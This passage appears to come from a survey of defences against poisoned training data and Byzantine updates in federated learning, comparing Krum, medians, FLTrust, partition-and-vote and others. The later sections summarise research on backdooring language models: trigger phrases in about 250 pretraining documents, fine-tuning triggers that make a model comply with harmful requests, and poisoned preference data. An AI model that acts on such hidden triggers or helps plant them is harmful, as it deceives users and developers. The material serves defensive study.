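| Min-Sum | Characters by many writers, Yan and colleagues | 22.4 | 10.9 | DnC: 75.1 | 0.2 / 0 / 0.3 |
| Min-Max | Digits, Mouri and colleagues | 13.6 | 8.3 | FLAME: 34.1 | 0.3 / 0 / 1.7 |
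| XFED | Digits, Mouri and colleagues | 15.2 | 7.4 | FLAME: 79.2 | 0.3 / 0 / 1.7 |

FLTrust lost the least in six of the seven tests, but it still lost 17 points on colour photographs, compared with two points in its designers' 2020 tests with representative trusted data. The last column also leaves out its need for trusted data. Mouri and colleagues object that keeping such data on the server violates a basic principle of federated learning. That seems too strict, since a curator can pay people to label examples without touching any contributor's records.

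The filters are the least predictable. DnC did best of the three on digits and worst on the characters. Each contributor to the character data is a person with their own handwriting, so honest updates vary a lot and an unusual writer is hard to distinguish from an attacker. DnC's performance also depended heavily on what the attackers could see. When they had no access to honest gradients, DnC lost 11.7 points on the characters under the tailored attack, instead of 45.4.

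Yan and colleagues' own method, RECESS, did better than all three defences under the tailored and Min-Sum attacks in the table. Under the tailored attack it lost 1.1 points on digits, 5.1 on colour photographs and less than one on the characters. But under A Little Is Enough it lost 4.7 points on colour photographs, more than any of the three. In RECESS, the server occasionally sends each contributor a test gradient, made by shrinking and slightly turning that contributor's last update, and checks the response. An honest contributor's updates keep moving the model steadily towards a fit with its own data, while an attacker who calculates poison from other people's updates tends to respond erratically. The server lowers the weight of contributors who respond badly over several tests.

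One weakness is that each contributor gets a different test, whereas in ordinary rounds everyone gets the same model. Attackers who compared what they had received would know that the server was testing them and could behave well for that round.

Comparing studies gives less reassurance than the table does, because two of them ranked FLAME and FoolsGold in opposite orders against the Min-Max attack. Mouri and colleagues found that the attack lowered accuracy on digits by 34 points with FLAME and by fewer than four with FoolsGold. In 2025, Fang and colleagues, also testing on digits with 20% attackers, found that it did FLAME no harm and raised FoolsGold's error rate from 9% to 25%. The studies used different networks, and only Fang and colleagues gave contributors different mixes of digits. If such changes can reverse the order of two defences, a curator can't safely choose between them from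 one paper.

Neither the studies in the table nor the FoundationFL experiments list a robust rule combined with contributors' momentum among the defences, although theory and earlier tests both favour it.

### How to score a defence

González and colleagues built the ByzFL software library partly because, they say, researchers write their own test code with their own assumptions, and new defences are often tested only in "narrow or overly specific settings". The library runs every defence against the same attacks, for any number of attackers and any degree of difference between contributors. For two of the attacks, A Little Is Enough and inner-product manipulation, it also tries a range of strengths in each round and uses the one that moves the aggregate furthest from the honest average.

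For each attack, the library records the highest test accuracy the model reached during training. The score is the lowest of these figures, so doing well against one attack cannot make up for failing against another. In an example with ten honest contributors and two attackers, the trimmed mean did well against the strengthened version of A Little Is Enough but badly against two other attacks.

It is sensible to judge a defence by its result under the worst attack, but using its highest accuracy at any point in training can overstate its protection. A model that reaches 90% accuracy and then collapses still scores 90%, even though a curator would need trusted test data to know which version to keep. Under the attack Fang and colleagues tested in 2019, the median's final error rate on digits was 28%, compared with 11% for the best model from any round.

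González and colleagues published ByzFL as a library with a few examples, without ranking the defences. Even the worst result across the attacks in a library can miss an attack that nobody has written yet.

### How many attackers are realistic?

Nearly all the figures above assume that one contributor in five is hostile. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is far too many, because production systems have very few compromised participants, and that simple defences are then enough. The argument carries some weight because Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had designed several of the strongest attacks a year earlier.

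Their argument concerns systems as large as those that train phone keyboards. Suppose an attacker controls 1,000 phones out of a million and the server picks 500 phones at random each round. About 60% of rounds would include none of the attacker's phones. The average would be 0.5 per round, compared with 100 if the attacker controlled 20% of all phones. Choudhary and colleagues, who disagree about the danger in general, accept that the earlier attacks barely affect training when less than 1% of contributions are corrupt.

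Fang and colleagues found that their attack on the median became effective once attackers made up more than 10 to 15% of contributors. They also tested attackers who could change only their data. Ten days of computing on one graphics processor produced 240 poisoned examples to add to 6,000 clean ones. These examples raised the error rate of a centrally trained classifier from 10% to 16%, but raised it by at most two percentage points in a federated system with robust rules. Attackers who sent malicious vectors directly raised the error rate under the trimmed mean from 12% to 27%.

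Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server*, found that even plain averaging partly withstood label swapping when the server randomly chose 40 of 200 contributors each round. They attribute this to the random selection, which keeps interrupting the attack.

The critics have partly answered the objection that large attacks are impractical. Mouri and colleagues show that attackers do not need to stay in contact, but in their main tests the malware still has to infect a fifth of the phones. Fang and colleagues' 2025 test with 1,000 contributors copies the layout of a production system, but it also assumes that attackers control 20% of contributors, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues dispute. Fake accounts would be a cheaper way to reach that share where anyone can join, though a provider that verifies its participants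 may catch them.

The argument from scale doesn't apply to small groups. If five hospitals train a model and one has a compromised server, the hostile share is 20%, and that hospital takes part in every round. This is enough to reach the share used in most of the tests. Hospitals are presumably harder to break into than phones, and Mouri and colleagues consider coordinated attacks on several of them unrealistic, but an attack on one hospital requires no coordination.

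Large systems have a similar problem when each round is small. If attackers controlled a fifth of all phones and the server picked only ten at random per round, they would fill at least half of the places in about one round in 30, and no robust rule's guarantee holds in such a round.

The two sides also disagree about what attackers know. Tailored attacks assume that the attacker knows the aggregation rule, and some also assume that it can read every honest update, which an encrypted connection should prevent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the server keep its rule secret and pick a new one each round from a hidden set.

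Suppose one attack does 30 points of damage against Krum and 4 against the median, while another does 4 against Krum and 30 against the median. An attacker who knows which rule the server uses can always do 30 points of damage. If the server switches between the two rules at random and the damage averages out, either attack does 17. In tests where 2.5 to 10% of participants were attackers, random switching did clearly better against tailored attacks than any fixed rule the attackers knew. It did no better than the fixed rules against attacks that aren't tailored to the rule, such as XFED.

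The evidence supports the view that the data used in standard tests are too easy. In experiments by Yan and colleagues, the trimmed mean lost 11 points on digits and 43 on colour photographs under the same attack with the same share of attackers. Results from the digits alone would have made the damage look moderate.

Neither side has much evidence about backdoors with a realistic share of attackers. The argument that a few attackers do little harm concerns overall accuracy, while the attack on Krum by Subramanian and colleagues placed three attackers among the ten contributors in each round. For a phone keyboard with a thousand hostile phones in a million, a more useful experiment would include one attacker every second round, use a trigger that appears in a few messages, and measure how long the backdoor survives between attacks.

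## Do these methods work on a single data set, such as one for a language model?

A company that trains a language model collects documents rather than receiving gradients from contributors. It can still use a robust aggregation rule by treating each document in a batch as a contributor, since each document has its own gradient. Sever filters individual examples in much the same way. Comparing the gradients takes a lot of computation, though. With a batch of 1,000 documents and a model of 10 billion parameters, the rule would have to compare 1,000 vectors of 10 billion numbers each, whereas ordinary training uses only their average.

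An attacker who can only write documents also seems less dangerous than a Byzantine contributor. Results about Byzantine gradients apply to this attacker only if documents can do similar damage.

### Turning a gradient attack into data

*Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) points out that a Byzantine contributor can do anything that poisoned data can, by training on that data and sending the result. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues proved that the reverse also holds in some systems in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022).

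In their setting, each user has a personal model fitted to the user's own data, and a shared model stays close to all the personal ones. The gradient that a user sends depends on the gap between the shared model and the user's personal model. Suppose an attacker knows a sequence of false gradients that settles on a fixed vector and brings the shared model to a chosen target. The attacker can get the same result with data:

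1. It works out which personal model would produce that vector if the user followed the procedure honestly.
2. It labels many inputs with the answers that this model would give, and trains on them. With enough examples, training recovers the model, and the model produces the vector.

The attacker now follows every instruction and could even show its records to the server.

The proof requires convex losses and false gradients that converge. It also requires that a user who supplies enough consistent data gets the model those data describe, which holds for linear and logistic regression. In linear regression, a single false record is enough for the attack, but its values must grow with the number of users, so a simple outlier check might catch it. An attacker can avoid this by spreading the effect over many records of ordinary size.

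In a test with handwritten digits, an attacker tried to make a model read every digit as the next one up. 2,000 false examples were enough for an effective attack on a model trained with 60,000 honest ones. The gradient version of the attack failed when the system penalised the plain distance between shared and personal models instead of the squared distance. This change works much like replacing the average with the geometric median.

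Limits on robust aggregation therefore apply to false records too. Farhadkhani and colleagues show that with four attackers among 20 users, no algorithm can guarantee an error below a quarter of the largest disagreement between honest users' models. In the earlier example of general and children's hospitals, the largest disagreement was 1 and the error was exactly 0.25.

The proof does not cover deep neural networks, because many parameter settings compute the same function and the data cannot distinguish between them. The theory still applies to a network's last layer if the other layers are fixed and the attacker can create inputs with the features the attack needs.

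Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, tested whole networks. They chose a malicious gradient and adjusted an image's pixels to bring the image's own gradient as close to it as possible. When such images made up 1% of each batch, three out of four training runs with plain SGD diverged. With MultiKrum set to tolerate 10% poison, 5% still reduced accuracy drastically. These images imitated the A Little Is Enough attack, and MultiKrum kept about 91% of them, compared with only 0.02% of the images designed to reverse the gradient.

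This attacker sees the model's parameters at every step and makes new images each time, which is impossible for someone who posts text on the web months before training begins. The attack also largely failed against Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step. With 1% poisoned images, the best accuracy under Adam was 66.3%, compared with 67.1% without an attack. When the attacker could send malicious gradients directly, accuracy fell to 10.2%, about the same as guessing. Poisoned data can thus do the same kinds of damage as malicious gradients, but less reliably in neural networks.

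### A limit that more data cannot remove

An older result, from Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, applies to every possible learning method. If each training example has a fixed chance η of coming from an adversary, no learner can guarantee an error rate below ε when η is ε/(1 + ε) or more. For ε = 10%, this threshold is 1/11, or about 9.1% of examples.

Suppose 10% of chest X-rays show a certain shadow, which always means pneumonia. Among 1,000 honest X-rays, 100 show the shadow and are labeled "pneumonia". The adversary adds 100 more with the shadow and labels them "healthy". The training data would be the same if the shadow were harmless and the adversary had instead added the 100 X-rays labeled "pneumonia". Whichever label the model gives to X-rays with the shadow, it is wrong about 10% of patients in one of the two cases. Collecting more X-rays would not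 help if the adversary still contributed the same share of them.

The adversary in this model has unlimited computing power and knows the state of the learning algorithm, but the attack on the X-rays uses neither. The adversary could do more harm if it could choose which honest examples to replace. It could relabel 100 of the 200 X-rays that show a more common shadow, which would create a tie over 20% of patients while controlling only 10% of the examples.

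A model can reduce its worst-case error by answering at random. If it tosses a coin whenever it sees the shadow, it misdiagnoses 5% of patients in both cases. In *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, Blanc (2026) proved that random answers generally halve the best guaranteed error, to ½ · η/(1 − η). This matches the threshold of 2ε/(1 + 2ε) in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), which is one example in six for ε = 10%. Hospitals are unlikely to want random diagnoses, so the older limit still applies to them.

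### Knowing the source of each example

The tie disappears if the learner is given the source of each X-ray. Suppose eleven hospitals supply 100 each. In each of the ten honest hospitals' data, about ten X-rays show the shadow, all labeled "pneumonia". The eleventh hospital's 100 X-rays all show the shadow and are labeled "healthy". These are the same 1,100 X-rays as before, but the learner can now use the fact that ten of the eleven sources agree on how to label the shadow.

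Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, turned this idea into a general method. Konstantinov and Lampert had measured the discrepancy between each source and the trusted data, but here the learner measures it between every pair of sources. It keeps each source that is close to at least half of the others and trains on all of their data. Because fewer than half of the sources are corrupt, any source it keeps must be close to an honest one, so a corrupt source can pass this check only if its data would do little harm.

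The method's error provably approaches the best possible as each source supplies more examples. Adding sources without adding examples per source is not enough to achieve this if the corrupt share stays the same. The method does not require trusted data or the number of corrupt sources.

Merging the data first loses this advantage. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that if a fifth of the sources are corrupt, any method that ignores the source labels has more than a one in twenty chance of an error above 3.1% on some problem that a perfect model could solve, however much data there is.

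The positive result assumes that all honest sources draw from the same population, so it gives no protection to a children's hospital, which draws from a different one. It also doesn't account for the computation needed to find the gaps, and they would be very hard to compute for a large network.

Another difficulty with web text is that one person can publish under many names. Farhadkhani and colleagues cite Facebook's removal of about 6 billion fake accounts in 2019 and argue that models should train only on data with a cryptographic signature from a known source. A signature shows who supplied a document, but a known source can still lie.

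### Splitting the data and taking a vote

If the sources are unknown, the curator can divide the data itself. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, do this in three steps:

1. A fixed formula, called a hash function, assigns each example to one of k parts. For images, they add up the pixel values and divide by k, and the remainder gives the part.
2. The curator trains a separate model on each part.
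3. To classify a new input, all k models vote, and the class with the most votes wins.

The assignment of examples to parts must depend only on the example itself. If the curator assigned examples in rotation, inserting one would move every later example to a different part and might change every model.

Suppose 50 models vote on a photograph. "Truck" gets 31 votes, "car" gets 12, and other classes get the remaining seven. Adding one training example changes one part of the data, so it changes at most one vote. At worst, it turns a vote for "truck" into a vote for "car", which reduces the lead of 19 by two. After nine additions "truck" still wins by 22 to 21, but a tenth could make "car" win by 22 to 21. A class that leads by 2p + 1 votes still wins after any p additions or deletions. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the new version may belong to a different part.

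Even a unanimous vote withstands at most k/2 changes, so more protection requires more models, each trained on less data. The table gives the results from 2020. "Changes withstood" is the number of additions or deletions for which at least half of the test images were still certain to be classified correctly. The training times are totals for one graphics processor, but the models can be trained in parallel.

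| Data | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| Colour photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| Colour photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| Colour photographs | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none | 5.0 hours |

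For digits, the protection sacrifices little accuracy. It covers changes equal to 0.8% of the data, and the vote is still right 93% of the time. For photographs, it covers only nine changes in a set of 50,000, and accuracy is 70%, while ordinary networks at the time exceeded 90%. Splitting the photographs into more parts made both figures worse, because a model trained on only 200 photographs is often wrong and the leads in the vote shrink. Every prediction also requires running all the models.

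If an attacker can change only labels, each model can learn general features from all the images and use only the labels in its own part of the data. With this approach and 1,000 parts, the models' vote on photographs reached 89.0% accuracy and withstood 392 false labels.

The argument about votes applies to any input, including one with a trigger, so the guarantee also covers backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains. The guarantee is pessimistic because it assumes that a single bad example gives the attacker full control of any model trained on it. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses information from inside the models to calculate how much false labels can actually change. There may be little room for a much better method. According to *Lethal Dose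 Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), this kind of voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the conjecture is true and the models learn from as few examples as possible.

### 250 documents

Researchers used to describe attacks on language models by the share of the training data that an attacker controls, for example 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on that share. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models saw about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The rest, which all had 600 million or 2 billion parameters, saw about 10 or 40. The training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in random positions.

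Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

Adding 250 poisoned documents to the training data raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. Training the largest models on over 20 times as much clean text did not prevent the attack.

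The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, when developers train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

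This is probably because clean text never contains the trigger, so it doesn't teach the model a different response. Training on clean data after the poisoned data did slowly weaken one backdoor. The researchers did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the safety training that developers normally add, and they left open whether more complex behaviour requires more poison.

Further experiments support the main finding but show that the number of poisoned examples needed varies. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models to answer in German when the user had a certain name. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the backdoor's highest success rate in each run stayed between 42% and 62%, even with 400,000 clean examples. With 500 poisoned examples, extra clean data weakened the backdoor once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. For some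 purposes, far fewer are enough. In one set of tests in *PoisonForge* (2026), ten poisoned examples gave average success rates of 16% to 67%, depending on the model and the design of the poison.

Backdoors that affect a model's actions as an agent seem to need much more poisoned data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and counted the trigger as working on a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. When 0.1% of the data was poisoned, the trigger worked on 20% of prompts after all the later training. When 0.0005% was poisoned, it worked on at most 1.4%. That is about 500,000 poisoned tokens, slightly more than the amount that made the models of Souly and colleagues write gibberish. The researchers ran each setting only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

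### Shares and counts

A guarantee that holds when 1% of the data is poisoned easily covers 250 documents, but it does not stop the backdoor. Sever's error limit, for example, is proportional to √ε, where ε is the poisoned share. When ε is 0.00016%, √ε is about 0.0013, so the poison can hardly affect the average gradient on clean text. As with the robust rules, this limit does not rule out a backdoor. Neither does Kearns and Li's limit, which concerns the error on ordinary examples.

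Measuring poisoned data as a share of the data set also misrepresents how much work an attack takes. If an attack needed 0.1% of the data, poisoning a model trained on 20 times as much text would take 20 times as many documents. When the number needed is nearly constant, the attacker needs about as many documents for the larger data set and has more places to put them. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could corrupt 0.27% of a typical pretraining data set through Wikipedia alone, which is well over a thousand times the share that was enough for their largest model.

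Partition-and-vote methods are better suited to this threat because they guarantee robustness to a specific number of poisoned examples. But a guarantee against 250 added documents requires a lead of 501 votes, and therefore at least 501 models. If the curator split the 260 billion tokens used for the largest model into 501 parts, each part would have about 520 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

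A vote among fewer models might still work well in practice. If the curator split the data into 20 parts, each would receive about a dozen of the 250 poisoned documents, and even 100 were too few to poison the models that Souly and colleagues tested. To control eleven of the 20 models, an attacker might need about 2,750 documents. This is an extrapolation from their results, not a guarantee. The curator would also still have to train and run 20 models, each on a twentieth of the text.

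### Human preference data

Developers also train language models on human preferences. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred ones. A dishonest rater can mark the harmful answer as better whenever the prompt contains a trigger. Such attacks have worked on reward models, which learn to predict people's preferences, and on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

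Preferences are especially hard to check because raters can honestly disagree. Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that an attacker can always claim its opinions are sincere, and that filtering out unusual opinions also removes those of minorities.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) applies partition-and-vote to fine-tuning and preference data. The models vote on each token in turn. This makes guarantees harder to obtain, because changing one token changes the text that the models use for all later votes.

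Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish between preventing any change and preventing a particular harmful one. Suppose 12 of 20 models vote for the word "You" and eight for "To". An attacker who corrupts three models can make "To" win, which may be harmless. To make a dangerous word with no votes win outright, the attacker would have to corrupt eight, because that word must beat both "You" and "To".

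For models trained on preferences, the method could guarantee that passages of only eight tokens, or about six words, would stay the same. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, was substantially more secure than direct preference optimization (DPO). When models chose which software tool to use, the method could rule out particular harmful choices even if an attacker had changed up to 0.5% of the data. In practical backdoor tests, voting reduced the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%, so it seems to protect models better than it can guarantee.

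The main computational burden comes after training, because every model in the vote has to run for every token. Fine-tuning only part of each model makes this faster but weakens the guarantees. The vote also protects only against poisoning in the data that the curator has divided. If all the models start from the same pretrained model and it contains a backdoor, they will all have that backdoor.

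## What must the curator know for each kind of defence to work?

At the end of their 2018 paper on TorMentor, Fung and colleagues hoped that outlier detection could replace the curator's validation data. They thought robust learning methods needed stronger assumptions, because the curator "now must specify a ground truth model".

Whether that last claim is right depends on which methods they meant. They cite two works for it. The first is also their source for RONI, the kind of check that TorMentor already used. The second, *Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare*, by Mozaffari Kermani, Sur-Kolay and colleagues, attacks six learning algorithms on five healthcare data sets and proposes countermeasures that track deviations in measures of accuracy. Measuring accuracy requires labels that someone accepts as correct, and detecting a deviation requires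 knowing the normal level. The claim is roughly fair for methods like these, although RONI needs trusted examples more than a trusted model.

Krum and the two medians do not need a reference from the curator. Krum needs only a value for f, the number of bad contributors to tolerate, and the medians do not need f at all. These rules instead assume that most contributors are honest and that honest contributions resemble one another. Yin and colleagues, for instance, assume that every training example is an independent draw from one distribution. There is then a single best model, and each honest machine provides a noisy estimate of the direction towards it, so the server can estimate that direction from the majority.

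### What the curator has to supply

Every defence needs an objective, which includes a measure of success as well as a loss function. Raynal and Troncoso (2024), in *On the Conflict of Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, show how a poor measure can hide an attack. They trained models to predict diabetes with ten participants, two of them malicious, using three robust methods. The error rate settled at 32%, matching the best result in the study whose set-up they copied. But all the models predicted "no diabetes" for every patient, and they were right 68% of the time only because most people in the data did not have the disease. A curator who had also measured the share of diabetic patients detected would have seen that it was zero.

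Apart from the objective, what the curator must know varies considerably between defences. The last column of the table shows whether a defence relies on each contributor having only one identity.

| Defence | Trusted data | Number to set | What honest contributions must be like | One identity each? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise and geometric median | None | None | Similar, and more than half of the total | Yes |
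| Krum, MultiKrum, trimmed mean, Bulyan | None | f | Similar, and at least n − f of them | Yes |
| Centred clipping | None | Radius τ | Mostly close to the previous aggregate | Yes |
| RONI in TorMentor | A validation set | Error threshold | Harmless to accuracy on the validation set | Partly, since puzzles slow down false names |
| Zeno | A few test examples per round | b, at least the number of faulty contributors | Helpful on the test examples | Yes, since b must cover false names |
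| FLTrust | About 100 representative examples | None | Within 90 degrees of the server's own update | Less than most |
| Auror | None | Gap α between clusters | In the larger cluster | Yes |
| FoolsGold | None | None | Different from one another | No |
| Sever | None | Limit σ on the spread of good gradients | Within that limit in every direction | No, it depends on the share of bad examples |
| Partition and vote | None | Number of parts | Numerous enough to train a model on each part | No, it counts examples |

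A defence with "None" under trusted data can still require the curator to know something about the contributors' data. To choose between Krum and FoolsGold, for example, the curator has to know whether honest contributors have similar data, but that data is on the contributors' machines. Contributors could send summaries of their data, but dishonest ones could falsify theirs.

A curator can easily check the identities of five hospitals, but checking those of anonymous volunteers is hard. TorMentor hides who its participants are, so it makes each of them solve computational puzzles. Fung and colleagues rely on the standard argument that false names do not help an attacker as long as honest participants control at least half of the computing power. The curator then depends on an assumption about computing power rather than identity, which may be no easier to verify. They also point out that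 a penalised attacker might rejoin under a new name, so the puzzle for joining must take long enough to deter this.

### When f is wrong

The number f is especially hard to choose because it describes the attackers. In the earlier example with seven contributors, the honest values were 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and both attackers sent 10. MultiKrum keeps the n − f contributions with the best scores and averages them, so the result depends directly on f:

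| f | Values kept | Result (honest average 1.04) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All seven | 3.60 |
| 1 | The honest five and one 10 | 2.53 |
| 2 | The honest five | 1.04 |
| 3 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 | 1.00 |

Setting f one too low causes an error of 1.49, while setting it one too high causes an error of only 0.04. The honest contributors in this example are nearly identical, however, so a high value may not be the better choice when they differ more.

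If none of the twenty hospitals is an attacker, and sixteen send 0 while four children's hospitals send 1, the true average is 0.2. The trimmed mean removes the f highest and f lowest values, so it returns 0.167 when f = 1, 0.125 when f = 2, 0.071 when f = 3 and 0 when f = 4. The children's hospitals lose influence as f increases and have none when f = 4.

Yang, Shi and Li (2025) proved in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* that this trade-off is general. With 20 contributors and no attackers, the limit of f/(n − f) given earlier means the squared error can reach at least 5% of the variance for f = 1 and 82% for f = 9. Yang, Shi and Li also found a similar trade-off in how fast gradient descent converges, and proved that their limits on its speed are tight.

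Default settings can discard many more updates than there are attackers. In Raynal and Troncoso's tests, MultiKrum kept (n + 3)/2 of the n updates. With 20 participants, it would discard eight or nine updates, although only two participants were attackers.

The curator cannot determine f from the contributions alone, since a hostile minority and an honest but unusual one can submit the same numbers. The curator has to estimate f from other information, such as who may join and how hard it would be to break into their machines. The curator could also try several values of f and compare the resulting models on held-out examples, but that requires trusted data, which these rules were supposed to make unnecessary.

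Thresholds raise the same problem, since TorMentor's strictest threshold penalised honest contributors too. Fung and colleagues conclude that the best settings depend on the data and the severity of the expected attacks, and leave choosing them to future work.

### Does a good judge have anything left to learn?

Raynal and Troncoso argue that better settings can't solve the problem. They divide most robust methods into distance-based methods, which measure how far an update is from some reference, and behaviour-based methods, which measure how an update changes the model's answers.

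A behaviour-based method scores an update θ by

R(θ; D) = π(θ; D) − π(θ*; D),

where D stands for all the inputs the model might meet, π is a measure such as the average loss, and θ* is a reference model or update. Nobody has all of D, so the judge has to use a sample S. The argument then considers two cases:

1. If S represents D well, the judge can tell good updates from bad ones. But the judge could also train a nearly optimal model on S alone, and so has little to gain from the other participants.
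2. If the others have data that would teach the judge a lot, S must be missing some part of D. The judge's scores are unreliable for that part, so harmful updates can get through.

For example, a general hospital with no X-rays of children could learn a lot from a children's hospital's updates but would struggle to check them. By the same argument, a server with test data good enough to judge every update could train the model by itself and send the result to everyone.

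To test this, Raynal and Troncoso used ten participants and images of handwritten digits. Nine participants held between 5% and 15% of the data each, and the tenth judged updates using varying amounts of data. Everyone was honest, so an update counted as harmful if it failed the same check run with the full data set. When the judge had a random 10% of the data, it accepted 31.5% of the harmful updates using a check that compares an update's loss with that of the judge's current model, and 36.9% using ERR, the leave-one-out check on error rates. When the judge had examples of only two digits, half of the updates it accepted were harmful. Its decisions improved sharply once it had examples of eight digits.

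These figures are high, but they give a barely harmful update the same weight as a ruinous one. Ten per cent of this data set is about 6,000 images. If an update changes whether the model is right on 1% of images, a test on 6,000 fresh images measures the change in error rate with a standard error of about 0.13 percentage points. ERR should rarely miss an update that raises the error rate by half a percentage point, so many of its mistakes were probably about updates that made almost no difference. Raynal and Troncoso argue that a real attacker would do much better by crafting updates to evade the check. That is likely, particularly if the attacker knows which digits the judge has never seen.

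The theorem behind the argument states that the ability to judge is proportional to the ability to learn alone. The proof is only a sketch, and it does not account for a difference between the two tasks. It uses a sample that is representative for every model the judge might consider, which guarantees successful learning, but judging requires accuracy only for the updates that actually arrive. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,340 examples are enough to measure the error rates of 20 fixed models to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence for all 20 together. For 20,000 models, about 2,720 are enough, however many parameters each model has.

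Judging can therefore take much less data than learning. FLTrust's 100 trusted digit images, for example, were much more useful for weighting contributions than for training a model. Semi-verified learning relies on the same difference, using a few verified examples to choose among candidate answers.

The advantage shrinks as the harm gets smaller, because detecting a small rise in the error rate takes far more examples. The calculation for 20 models also assumes that the attackers have not seen the test examples and that the examples come from the right population. Raynal and Troncoso's argument is well supported for subtle damage and for kinds of input missing from the judge's data, but it doesn't establish that every competent judge has little to learn.

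### Small steps over many rounds

If a server accepts any update within a distance δ of its reference, an attacker can stay just inside this limit in every round and move the model a total distance T in about T/δ rounds. A smaller δ slows the attacker, but it also slows honest contributors.

Raynal and Troncoso showed this with self-centred clipping, in which there is no server and each participant shortens any update that is further than a threshold, δ, from its own. Two of the 20 participants were attackers. With δ = 0.5, the models learned nothing, even without an attack. With δ = 1, they learned more, but the attackers gained some influence. With δ = 5, honest participants learned quickly, but the attackers could take over completely. Letting each participant set δ from the spread of the updates it received made the problem worse, because attackers could nearly triple δ by sending vectors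 that increased the spread.

But adding up the attacker's steps ignores the honest contributors, who push back. Suppose the loss is ½x², so the honest gradient is x, and the attackers can shift the aggregate by 0.2 in every round. With a step size of 0.1, the update is

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 0.1 · (xₜ − 0.2).

The attackers' pushes add up to 20 over 1,000 rounds, but if x starts at 0, it never passes 0.2, where the honest gradient cancels the attack. This is why proofs of bounded error can hold for any number of rounds. The exception is a direction in which the honest contributors' loss is flat. No honest gradient opposes the attack there, so a patient attacker could use such a direction to install a backdoor.

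Some of the other experiments are harder to interpret. In one, the attackers sent roughly the negative of the sum of everyone else's updates, a vector that would override a plain average. Raynal and Troncoso report that this attack eventually took control of models trained with MultiKrum when participants held different data. It is unclear why MultiKrum kept a vector so far from those of all 18 honest participants. In a steering task with one attacker among eleven cars, two of the three methods produced models that always drove straight ahead. But the researchers trained for 300 passes through the data instead of the 3,000 in the study they followed, which may partly explain this result.

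A revised version from July 2024 also includes a theorem about distance-based methods, again with only a sketch of a proof. The theorem concerns perfect detection, in which a method lets through no malicious updates. It is compatible with the guarantees for robust aggregation rules because those are weaker than perfect detection, and allow a rule to keep every attacker's vector as long as the total error stays within a limit.

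In the published version, *On the Conflict Between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, Raynal and Troncoso (2025) use stronger language. They say they prove the conflict, and conclude that these methods are unsuitable for high-stakes uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The evidence supports the narrower claim that participants who learn from others always accept some risk of manipulation. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on the alternative, since a hospital with 30 patients also takes a risk by training alone.

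### When honest contributors disagree

In all these arguments there is a correct answer that a well-informed judge could recognise, but questions put to human raters often have none. Suppose ten people say how cautious a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10. All answer honestly, six with 8 and four with 3. The average is 6, the median is 8, and the value that best satisfies the least satisfied person is 5.5. More data about the raters would not show which of these is correct, so the curator has to choose one as part of defining the objective.

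Raters may also exaggerate to get their way. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* that work on Byzantine learning usually assumes an honest majority, whereas here everyone may want to pull the result towards their own view. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting what they want.

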